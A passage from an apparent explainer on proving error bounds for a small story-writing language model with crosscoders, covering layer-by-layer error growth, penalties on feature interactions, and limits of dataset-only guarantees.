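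Since it is not perfect, the proof has to track the error from layer to layer. Let ε be the limit on the error before a layer, and let K be the most by which the layer can magnify a difference between two inputs. The limit after the layer is then

K·ε + the new error that arises at this layer.

Part of the new error comes from treating each feature as if it acted on its own, and the rest comes from the difference between the result of doing so and the crosscoder's reconstruction of the next layer. At the final layer, the accumulated bound limits how far the model's output can be from the crosscoder's prediction.

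The error limit from this formula can grow quickly with the number of layers. If K is 2 and each layer adds an error of 0.1, the limit is 0.3 after two layers and about 102 after ten. The actual errors may partly cancel, but the formula does not account for that.

The study reports informative bounds within a single MLP layer, but not for a whole model. It also looks for ways to reduce the error from interactions between features. For each hidden unit and each input, the method keeps only the feature with the largest effect and treats the rest as error. In a crosscoder for a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories, that feature accounted for only 30% of the total effect on average.

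Penalizing interactions during the crosscoder's training raised this share to 60% with almost no loss of reconstruction quality, and to 80% with about 20% more reconstruction error. In one test on the model's second layer, the researchers kept only the largest feature at each unit. With a moderate penalty, this retained 63% of the performance that the full reconstruction recovered, compared with 10% for an ordinary crosscoder. A stronger penalty made the full reconstruction much worse.

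Even a successful proof of this kind would bound only the model's average error on a given dataset, whereas the proofs of Gross and colleagues for the largest-number task cover every sequence the network can receive. To bound the output range over all texts, the method would also need a limit on the crosscoder's error for texts outside the dataset.
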